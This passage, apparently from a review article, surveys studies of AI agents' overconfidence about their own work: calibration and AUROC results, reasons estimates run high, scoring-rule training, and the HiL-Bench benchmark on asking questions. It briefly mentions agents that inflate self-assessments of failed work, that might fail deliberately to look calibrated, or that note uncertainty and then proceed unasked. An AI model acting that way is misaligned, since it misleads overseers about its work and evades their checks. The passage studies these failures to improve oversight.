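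½ × (share of solvable tasks accepted − share of unsolvable tasks accepted)

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every offer, declines every offer or chooses at random. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per offer.

After eight offers, half of them unsolvable, every model still predicted a success rate above 50% on the ninth. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little but accepted far fewer offers, taking about half by the fifth, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also made much more money with experience. Their AUROC improved only slightly, so they had not become much better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. They could already do this to some extent at the start, but it did little for their profit while they accepted too many offers of both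 kinds.

The researchers then checked whether the models' choices were consistent with their stated estimates. They grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time, and looked for the cutoff in each group that best separated accepted offers from declined ones. These cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all decisions. They also reveal how a model weighs gains against losses. If *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars, and its cutoff is *t*, then at the cutoff accepting and declining are equally good:

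*t* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

For example, suppose a model with no money yet accepts an offer only if it estimates its chance of success at above 80%. If *u*(0) is 0 and *u*(1) is 1, then *u*(−1) is −4, so losing a dollar weighs four times as much as gaining one. For every model, the calculated value rose with wealth, as it should for a rational agent. Every model was also averse to risk, which partly offset its overconfidence. When the cutoff is high, even a small drop in a model's estimates can put many offers below it.

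The models chose roughly rationally given their estimates, and they lost money because the estimates were too high. This suggests that better estimates would lead to better decisions. But each model wrote its estimate and decision in the same short reply, which makes it easy for the two to agree. The stakes also never changed, and a model that applies a consistent cutoff may fail to adjust it when errors have worse consequences, as the models that Wang and colleagues tested did. Better self-knowledge could also help a misaligned agent choose the harmful actions most likely to succeed.

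### Estimates of finished work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of real software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. One instance of a model wrote the patch, or set of code changes, and other instances of the same model estimated the chance that the patch would succeed. These other instances could read files and search the project but could not run code or tests.

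One estimate came before any work and was based on the task description and the existing code. After the work, an ordinary reviewer judged whether the patch was correct. A second reviewer was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
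| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Before starting, Gemini rated success as almost certain on nearly every task, so its estimates could hardly rank the tasks by likelihood of success. The next table gives the AUROC of each estimate, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Model | Before | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
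| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

For all three models, the ordinary reviewer, which saw the patch, was slightly worse at ranking the tasks than an instance that saw only the task. The intervals are wide because each model solved at most 35 tasks, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Surprisingly, though, seeing the patch didn't clearly help. In one task about a web browser's dark mode, the estimate based on the task alone was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw a plausible patch and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

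Looking for bugs lowered the estimates by 12 to 15 percentage points. In a task for the online catalogue Open Library, the ordinary reviewer saw a one-line addition that matched the surrounding code and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the new field and estimated 25%. This patch also failed. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, which is trivial compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

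Suppose a company gives such an agent 100 tasks, accepts any patch that the reviewer rates at 70% or higher, and sends the rest to an engineer. The three models together solved about 28% of their tasks, so about 72 of the 100 patches would fail. The ordinary reviewer rated 72% of failing patches at 70% or higher, so the company would accept about 52 failing patches. The bug-finding reviewer rated 45% of failing patches that high, so the company would accept about 32.

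Even if each reviewer also accepts all 28 good patches, only 35% of accepted patches work under ordinary review and 47% under bug-finding review. With a threshold of 70%, at least 70% should work. That threshold is correct when an error is 3.3 times as bad as a question. If each question counts as 1, the weighted total of errors and questions for the 100 tasks is about 193 under ordinary review (52 errors and 20 questions) and about 147 under bug-finding review (32 errors and 40 questions). Bug-finding review is a substantial improvement that takes little extra effort, but the company would still do better to ignore both reviewers and send every patch to the engineer, which brings the total down to 100.

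### Why rescaling the estimates is not enough

If the estimates are too high by a predictable amount, the obvious repair is to lower them. This worked for Agent B in the invented example. Kaddour and colleagues tried a standard method called Platt scaling on the ordinary reviews by GPT-5.2-Codex. It replaces each estimate *s* with

1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

and chooses *a* and *b* to fit known results.

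Expected calibration error groups the success estimates into bands and averages the gap between the mean estimate and the success rate in each band, giving more weight to bands with more tasks. Rescaling cut this error from 0.42 to 0.01, whereas bug-finding review cut it only to 0.30. For comparison, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports errors between 0.24 and 0.66 for agents based on GPT-5.1, across five sets of tasks and three ways of eliciting confidence.

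A reviewer that gave every patch 35% would also have an error of about 0.01, so the low error does not solve the problem. Rescaling applies the same curve to every estimate, so it leaves their order unchanged, and GPT's AUROC stays at 0.58. GPT therefore resembles Agent A, which was calibrated but could not tell its good work from its bad.

By a rough calculation, an agent that compares such estimates with a threshold of 75% would escalate almost every task, and with a threshold of 25% it would proceed on about 95% of them. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's ratings of good and bad patches form two bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.58 then puts their centres only 0.29 standard deviations apart. After rescaling, a patch rated one standard deviation above the midpoint gets an estimate of 42%, and one rated two above gets 49%. An estimate of 75% would require a rating six standard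 deviations above the midpoint, which practically never occurs.

Rescaling gives the company no useful autonomy, but it is still worth doing because asking about everything is better than letting 52 failures through.

Bug-finding review may make some models slightly better at ranking good patches above failing ones. GPT's ratings fell by 11 points on good patches and 12 on failing ones, which is no better than subtracting a constant from every rating. Gemini's fell by 5 points on good patches and 18 on failing ones, and Claude's by 8 and 16. The larger drops on failing patches for Gemini and Claude are in the right direction, but they could be due to chance because there were so few successes.

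### Combining estimates and asking other models

Kaddour and colleagues also combined each model's estimate from before the task with its estimate from an ordinary review afterwards. Taking the lower of the two reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but hardly changed the AUROC. Taking the higher raised the AUROC to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, but also produced the worst overconfidence of any method, about 45 points. Rescaling could remove this overconfidence. With only 100 tasks, however, the gain in AUROC may be due to chance.

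Models from different companies tend to be wrong together, so an engineer learns little from seeing three of them agree that a task will succeed. Before the work began, all three agreed on whether the attempt was more likely to succeed or fail in 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Out of 100 tasks, that is about 11 correct agreements and 76 wrong ones. After a bug-finding review, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right in 38% of those cases, or about 17 correct agreements and 27 wrong ones. The two conditions differed in both timing and instructions, so looking for bugs may not explain all of the improvement.

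Models also overrate work that other models produced. In a small test with 25 tasks, the ratings were too high for every combination of rating model and model that wrote the patches. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### Self-ratings by models released in 2026

Reports that coding agents overrate their own work by about 20 points come from an appendix to *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), which mainly studied whether agents can estimate and control how long they work. In preliminary experiments, agents also scored themselves from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench, where an agent receives a compiled program with its documentation and has to write the source code from scratch. The official score is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes.

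Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 averaged 65% and 61%, and both overrated themselves by an average of 20 points. Their self-scores had little relation to how well they did on a particular task. In Moore and Healy's terms, this is overestimation of performance. It differs from overconfidence as defined earlier because the agents estimated a score and gave no probability of success. The prompt was also ambiguous, since it asked for a score based on the agent's "own sense of effort". A reader of *your agents are not time aware*, an earlier post about the same experiments, pointed out that an agent could take this as asking how hard it had tried.

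The researchers asked the next generation of models "How well did you do?" in a separate message after the work. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently overrated itself and gave scores in the mid-90s to several programs that had scored below 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5 is an exception to the general pattern, but a weak one. It passed about 97% of the tests, so it had almost no room to overrate itself on average. The same reader suggested that asking afterwards may imply that the work fell short. The experiments didn't test this, because they changed the models and the timing of the question together. On one of the hardest programs, the source code of the PHP language, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both estimated their scores at about 70%, but they actually scored 7% and 14.5%. An agent that underrates its good work and greatly overrates its worst work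 will ask about the wrong tasks.

The agents were optimistic about succeeding, but they usually overestimated how long their work would take. In the main experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 forecast their completion times on 222 tasks, and between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were too long. An engineer therefore cannot infer from an agent's cautious time estimate that its estimate of success is cautious too.

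Overconfidence appears milder in agents that answer questions. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Almost all its answers had at least 90% confidence, so no practical threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 did much better on clean material, with average confidence of about 92% and accuracy of 89%. A company that accepted only Fable 5's answers above 90% confidence and checked the rest would have accepted 97 answers, 5 of them wrong, and checked 26, 8 of them wrong. When the evidence was buried in other material, Fable 5's confidence fell less than its accuracy, which widened the gap to about 8 percentage points.

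The same model's calibration can vary with the kind of task. On the single questions of *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 75% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.14. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, its error was 0.37 when it reviewed its own patches. Good calibration on exam-style questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent will accurately judge its own work on a long coding task.

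### Does confidence rise or fall during a task?

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether agents judge their chances of success better as they learn more about a task. They used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 software problems that is easier than SWE-bench Pro. Ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, had up to 70 tool calls per problem. After each call, the agent estimated its chance of eventual success. The researchers stated in the prompt that the quality of these estimates mattered more than solving the problem.

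All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Kaddour and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents' estimates of their success fell during a run. After 25%, 50% and 75% of each run, the average estimates were 67%, 63% and 47% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 87%, 80% and 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 58%, 37% and 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27% of the tasks, so it was underconfident by the 75% point.

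Two further studies differ on whether agents become less confident during a task when they are heading for a wrong answer. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web for obscure facts and answer expert questions, stating their confidence at every step. Compared with the average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher on correct runs and 6 points lower on incorrect ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined agents that discuss a question with one another. Their confidence rose by 5.5 points when the final answer was right and by 10.5 points when it was wrong, ending near 90% in the wrong cases.

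| Study | Who gave the estimate | Tasks | Models | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | The working agent, after each tool call | Software problems | OpenAI and Claude models up to late 2025 | Up for Claude Sonnet models, down for GPT-4o |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Another instance of the model, reading the unfinished run | Harder software changes | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | Down for all three |
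| Li and colleagues | The working agent, at each step | Web research and expert questions | Five open models | Up at the end if right, down if wrong |
| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | Agents in a discussion | Group question answering | Language models in groups | Up, more so if wrong |

The two software studies don't conflict simply because different companies made the models, since estimates for Claude models rose in one study and fell in the other. The conflict more likely comes from who gave the estimate. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked an outside reader and told it to consider whether the agent showed signs of confusion. This explanation remains unproven, because Kaddour and colleagues also used harder tasks and neither study asked both the working agent and an outside reader about the same run.

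The timing of the estimates probably also explains part of the difference. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to all the remaining steps, so their later averages include many estimates from agents that had just declared the job done. Kaddour and colleagues took their mid-run estimates before the end, and their reviewers became confident again when they had a finished patch to examine. Claude's average rose from 17% at the three-quarter point to 61% on ordinary review. Both studies found high confidence in completed work, which is when an agent decides whether to hand it over unchecked.

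A change in confidence is useful for escalation only if it differs between runs that will succeed and runs that will fail. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the two groups' average confidence levels stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, and Claude's confidence fell slightly more on the runs that succeeded. At first, the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested were better at separating successes from failures, because they quickly gained confidence on problems they went on to solve. Later their confidence gradually rose on the failures as well, and their AUROC fell below its starting value. Models with hidden reasoning were no better at separating the two than models without it.

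Li and colleagues found that estimates improved sharply at the end of a run. Halfway through, no measure of uncertainty had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way all were still below 0.70. On completion, the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85. Their explanation is that research agents often drop one line of search and start another, on average 8.5 times per run in one set of questions, so an early estimate may refer to an approach the agent later abandons. The 0.85 on completion is far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 for ordinary review of patches. One plausible reason is that a research agent can see whether it has found a page that fits all the clues, whereas a reviewer who can't run the code has no comparable check.

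An average over the whole run can hide changes in calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration at several points along runs of up to 50 steps and found overconfidence late in the run that disappeared when all the points were pooled. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict the outcome better than the step number alone.

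For web research, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, which worked better in their experiments than interrupting it midway. This is sensible when a failed run wastes only computing time. But an agent merging address columns on a live database may delete the old column halfway through, and a reliable estimate at the end would come too late to prevent that.

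## Why success estimates run high, and what training can change

Researchers have proposed several reasons why agents overestimate their success. Developers grade answers in a way that rewards guessing, and people prefer confident wording. Agents may also fail to account for how small errors add up, overrate whichever plan looks best, or have no memory of how hard a task was. These causes can act together, but the evidence for some is much better than for others.

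### Grading that rewards guesses

Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that under such pass-or-fail grading a model never gains by admitting doubt, since even a poor guess has some chance of earning the point. Asking for clarification also earns nothing. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which counts whether a software patch passes its tests.

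Suppose a coding agent receives 100 tasks and knows that it has a 90% chance of success on each of 60 easy tasks and a 20% chance on each of 40 hard ones. If it tries everything, it will succeed at 62 tasks on average and fail at 38. If it asks an engineer about the hard tasks, it will succeed at 54 on average and fail at 6. The table gives its total score if a success earns 1 point and a question earns 0.

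| Penalty for a failure | Threshold for trying | Tries all 100 | Asks about the 40 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 62 | 54 |
| 1 | 50% | 24 | 48 |
| 3 | 75% | −52 | 36 |
| 9 | 90% | −280 | 0 |

Without a penalty for errors, the agent that never asks scores higher. Any penalty above a quarter of a point reverses the ranking. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in a test's instructions and setting the penalty to match.

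The mathematics is certain, but it explains why an agent acts when it is unsure, not why it overestimates its chances. The agent in the example correctly estimates that it will fail most of the hard tasks, and it tries them because trying raises its expected score. Pass-or-fail grading doesn't reward the agent for claiming a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 20%, but it doesn't reward an accurate estimate either, so it won't correct an estimate that something else has inflated.

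There is some experimental evidence that pass-or-fail rewards also make stated confidence less accurate. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. On six other sets of questions, the model's accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, but its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. After training, it got 46% of the answers wrong, so it would have had the same calibration error if it had claimed to be certain every time.

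The same model was already badly overconfident before this training, so pass-or-fail rewards can't be the only cause. A survey of benchmarks also doesn't show which rewards developers used to train the leading agents.

### Confident wording wins approval

Many models also go through preference training. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its scores then serve as the reward. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence. They made two copies of the same answer, adding a confidence rating of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when the answer had lost the original comparison.

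That bias is well demonstrated for the reward models tested, but its effect on the finished models is less clear. On common-sense questions, models gave a wide range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards. The paper concludes that the training worsens calibration, but its own results are mixed. When Mistral 7B answered directly, without reasoning first, its calibration error rose on five of six test sets, each time by less than 0.02. For Llama 3 8B, the error fell on four of the six. Accuracy rose on those four, which can lower the error by itself.

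One of their remedies takes the confidence statement off the answer before the reward model sees it. If *r* is the score of the bare answer, *r̄* the running average of such scores and *s* the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the new reward is

*r* + 2(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − ½)

For an answer that is one point better than average, stating 100% confidence adds a point to the reward and stating 0% subtracts one. For an answer one point worse than average, the effects are reversed. With this reward, Llama 3 8B had a calibration error of 0.05 on the common-sense questions, compared with 0.17 after ordinary preference training, and about the same accuracy. On school mathematics answered directly, where the model was right about one time in ten, the error fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. The method compares answers with one another and never with the correct answer, so a model that is nearly always wrong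 can still be rewarded for confidence in its better wrong answers.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the address merge takes 50 commands, all of which have to work. If the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing the job is *p*⁵⁰. This is 61% if *p* is 99%, but only 22% if *p* is 97%. So an agent that thinks it is 99% reliable per command when it is really 97% reliable overestimates its chance of finishing the job by 39 points. If it should escalate whenever its chance of success is below 75%, it will take on jobs of up to 28 commands without asking, when its limit should be 9.

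Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and warn that its assumptions are simplifications. An agent that runs tests and fixes what it broke will succeed more often than the formula predicts, while one whose accuracy falls as it works will succeed less often. In the paper's main experiment, a model was given a list of words, each with a number, and had to add one word's number to a running total at every turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, though, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

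Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later accuracy dropped further. Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. An agent that does will be too optimistic about a long job if it judges by how well its first few commands went.

Compounding errors explain why long tasks fail. They make success estimates too high only if agents don't account for them. That agents don't is still a conjecture, because the experiment measured models' accuracy but not their predictions of success. Compounding also can't be the main cause of overconfidence, because the models that Barkan and colleagues tested were overconfident even on short Python tasks, where errors have little room to accumulate.

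### Choosing the option that looks best

An agent can be overconfident about the plan it chooses even if its estimates are right on average. Suppose it considers three ways to merge the address columns, each with a true 60% chance of success. Its estimate for each plan is equally likely to be 40%, 60% or 80%, independently of the others, and it picks the plan with the highest estimate.

There are 27 equally likely combinations of three estimates. The highest is 80% in 19 of them, 60% in 7 and 40% in 1, so the chosen plan's estimate averages

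(19 × 80% + 7 × 60% + 1 × 40%) / 27 ≈ 73%

The agent is overconfident by 13 points about a plan that will work 60% of the time. It should always ask before acting, because 60% is below its threshold of 75%. If it had thought of only one plan, it would wrongly go ahead without asking a third of the time. That rises to 70% with three plans and 98% with ten, even though none of the plans is any better.

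Smith and Winkler introduced this effect as the optimizer's curse in 2006, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) recounts. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates it to overfitting in machine learning, where the choice that looks best on the available data does worse on new data. Picking the plan with the highest estimate is still sensible, because plans differ in quality and a higher estimate is usually some evidence of a better plan, but it is a mistake to assume that the estimate is accurate.

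The same thing happens when an agent decides which tasks to keep. Suppose it has 90 tasks, each with a true success probability of 60%, and rates them with the same noisy estimates. With a threshold of 75%, it asks a human about the 60 tasks it rates at 40% or 60%, keeps the 30 it rates at 80%, and succeeds at 18 of those. Its average estimate over all 90 tasks equals its success rate, so it isn't overconfident overall, but it overestimates its success rate by 20 percentage points on the 30 tasks that no human checks.

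A calibrated agent would avoid this, because it would succeed at 80% of the tasks where it estimated an 80% chance of success. A company should compare estimates with results on the tasks the agent doesn't escalate, since an average over all tasks can hide overconfidence on those.

Nobody has measured how much of agents' overconfidence comes from selection. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's results on the conjectures it picked fit the pattern, but they don't show how it would have done on those it passed over. Agents also overestimate their success on tasks researchers assign them, so selection adds to an existing bias.

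### Judging work without a memory of doing it

People usually have some sense of how well they did on a task. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots do too. In one of their five studies, people and models guessed what 20 hand-drawn sketches depicted. They estimated their score after a short practice round with feedback, and again after the main round without feedback.

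| | Correct out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

ChatGPT did as well as people and forecast its score about as accurately, but playing the game made it much more confident. Gemini got almost everything wrong, yet afterward it estimated its score at 14. Both could still rank their guesses by how likely they were to be right. ChatGPT's confidence in individual guesses had an AUROC of 0.76, close to people's 0.79, so it distinguished better guesses from worse ones fairly well even though it poorly estimated how many were right.

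Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on their memory of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models have no such memory. This is an interpretation, since the studies didn't vary what either group could remember. A lack of memory also doesn't explain all the results. In a trivia game with 22 questions, Claude Haiku 3.5's estimate became more accurate, falling from 14.8 to 13.7 when its actual score was 13.2. People's estimate became less accurate, falling from 11.2 to 9.7 when they had got 11.5 right.

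A model may also become more confident by reading its own output. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated policy questions and privately estimated their chance of winning after each of three speeches. Their average confidence rose from 73% to 83%, although only one side can win a debate. Even when a model debated a copy of itself and the prompt stated that its chance of winning was exactly 50%, its confidence rose from 50% to 57%. Neither side had received any feedback from a judge to suggest it was ahead. An agent's confidence may rise in a similar way when it rereads a plausible patch it wrote, but the comparison is loose because these debates had no right answer to check.

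*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's account for Carnegie Mellon University of the sketch study, quotes Oppenheimer's suggestion that models might do better after thousands or millions of trials. Training can provide those trials, if the reward depends on how accurate the estimates are.

### Rewarding honest estimates

Damani and colleagues did this by subtracting the Brier score from the usual pass-or-fail reward. If *q* is the stated probability of success and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the reward for a single task is

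*y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A success stated at 90% earns 0.99. A failure stated at 90% earns −0.81, but a failure stated at 20% earns only −0.04.

If the true probability is *p*, the average Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can't change the last term by stating a different number, and the first is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the average penalty is lowest when the model states the true probability. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. With a true probability of 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%. The rule has this property because it squares the difference. If the penalty were the absolute difference between *q* and *y*, it would average 0.48 for stating 60% and only 0.40 for stating 100%, so the model would do best to exaggerate.

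A model might also try to look well calibrated by failing on purpose and predicting the failure. Under this reward, a deliberate failure stated at 0% scores 0. An honest attempt with probability *p* of success scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, so any attempt that could succeed scores higher than a deliberate failure, and the score rises with the chance of success. The logarithmic rule is also a proper scoring rule and rewards honest estimates, but it can make deliberate failure the better choice. Under it, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success would score about −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate failure.

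The table shows results for the model trained on questions about several paragraphs. The last two columns are averages over the six other question sets.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
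| Brier score added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Training with the Brier score nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also improved discrimination, which rescaling the estimates afterwards cannot do. On mathematics, the calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the pass-or-fail reward. Prompting the pass-or-fail model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

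An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. On these, the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. A company that relied on the model's estimates for a new kind of work would have to test them again.

The reward also still encourages guessing. An attempt with an honest estimate always earns more than 0, so if asking earns 0, an agent that sees a 20% chance of success would do best to state that estimate and go ahead. Getting the agent to ask when its estimate is low takes something else, such as a program that applies the escalation threshold or separate training in when to ask.

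### Calibration training for agents

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied such rewards to agents that search for information. They first found that training a small Qwen model to use search raised its confidence in wrong answers, while training it to run code lowered that confidence. On factual questions that the model got wrong with or without search, its average confidence rose from 88% when it answered from memory to 95% after training. On mathematics problems that it got wrong with or without running code, its confidence fell from 97% to 89%. They suggest this is because search returns plausible but noisy text, while code gives a definite result. That is reasonable, but the two tools were tested on different subjects, which may explain part of the contrast.

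They also criticise the plain Brier reward because a right answer given with 0% confidence earns no more than a wrong answer given with 0% confidence. Their version gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0. It cut calibration error by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%, while accuracy stayed competitive. It has separate weights for confidence in right and wrong answers, and a model maximises its expected reward by stating its true confidence only if the two weights are equal. If the weight for right answers were twice as large, a model with a 50% chance of being right would earn the most on average by stating 67%.

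An agent deciding whether to continue needs to know whether the whole task will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent to state its chance of eventual success at every step, scoring each estimate against the final result. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent's task completion rate stayed at about 20%.

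Much of that improvement came from learning that failure is common. Average confidence over all steps fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful runs. Failed runs are longer, so they contribute more steps. An agent that always stated 6% would have had almost no calibration error but, like Agent A, no discrimination. Discrimination also improved. On the first three steps of each run, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

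Hathidara then separated two abilities that a single AUROC combines, predicting which tasks the agent will fail and predicting which attempts at the same task will fail. In ALFWorld, the gain was mainly in predicting which tasks would fail. The agent recognised hard tasks earlier, at its first step, but got no better at telling a good attempt from a bad one. In TextWorld, a second text game, it did get better at telling attempts apart, but only in the first few steps.

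For oversight, recognising hard tasks early is the more useful ability, because the agent can hand a task over before it has changed anything. This helps less when a task looks routine at first, such as a database merge that goes wrong at the twentieth command. Even after training, the agent was still overconfident at the steps where its stated confidence was highest, which are the steps where it would go ahead without asking. The experiments used small models in text games, and it is unknown how well the method works for leading agents on real software.

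## Noticing missing information and turning doubt into a question

Before an agent can ask a useful question, it has to notice that something is missing. Suppose some customers in a database have a different address in each column, and the company never said which one to keep. An agent that overlooks this will merge the columns by its own rule, and its success estimate will be high because it sees no problem. An agent that does notice still has to ask the company. It might instead write in its working notes that the right address is unclear, then run the merge anyway.

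### A test that agents cannot pass without asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested both steps together. The researchers, from the data company Scale AI, took 150 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 150 tasks from BIRD, where an agent answers a question by writing a database query in the language SQL. Trained annotators then put three to five blockers into each task. A blocker is a gap or contradiction that the agent cannot resolve without asking. The 1,131 blockers are of three kinds:

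- Missing information (42%). A task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" but nothing defines how fast is quick.
- Ambiguous requests (36%). A task concerns countries in the Middle East, and different users would include different countries.
- Contradictory information (22%). A task asks about schools in northern California but names schools in the south.

Agents discover most blockers only after they start working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers in SQL tasks when it could look at the database, but 11% when it could only read the task and ask questions. An agent therefore cannot ask all its questions at the start.

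The agent sends its questions to a simulated human. Another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing information; otherwise, it receives the words "irrelevant question". The agent gets no information from a very general question, and no question can resolve more than one blocker. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers kept only tasks that models passed at most 5% of the time without asking. They also required that at least one model usually pass each task when it had all the information.

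### Scoring the questions

The researchers score an agent's questions with three quantities:

- Question precision = questions that target a blocker / all questions asked
- Blocker recall = blockers resolved / all blockers in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five blockers and resolves four of them. Its recall is 80%, its precision is 4/50, or 8%, and its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

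Ask-F1 can favour the wrong agent when errors are serious. An agent that asks one good question about this task and then proceeds has a precision of 100%, a recall of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%, but its work will fail because four blockers remain. An agent that resolves all five blockers with 50 questions has an Ask-F1 of only 18% but can finish the task. If an error is 100 times as bad as a question, the first agent's total penalty is 101 and the second's is 50. A company with a lot at stake should look at recall first, but not only at recall. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns that extra questions can fill an agent's context with irrelevant or unusable information, which offsets their benefit.

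The table gives the main results. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts is correct.

| Model and task type | Passed, all information given | Passed, option to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
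| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
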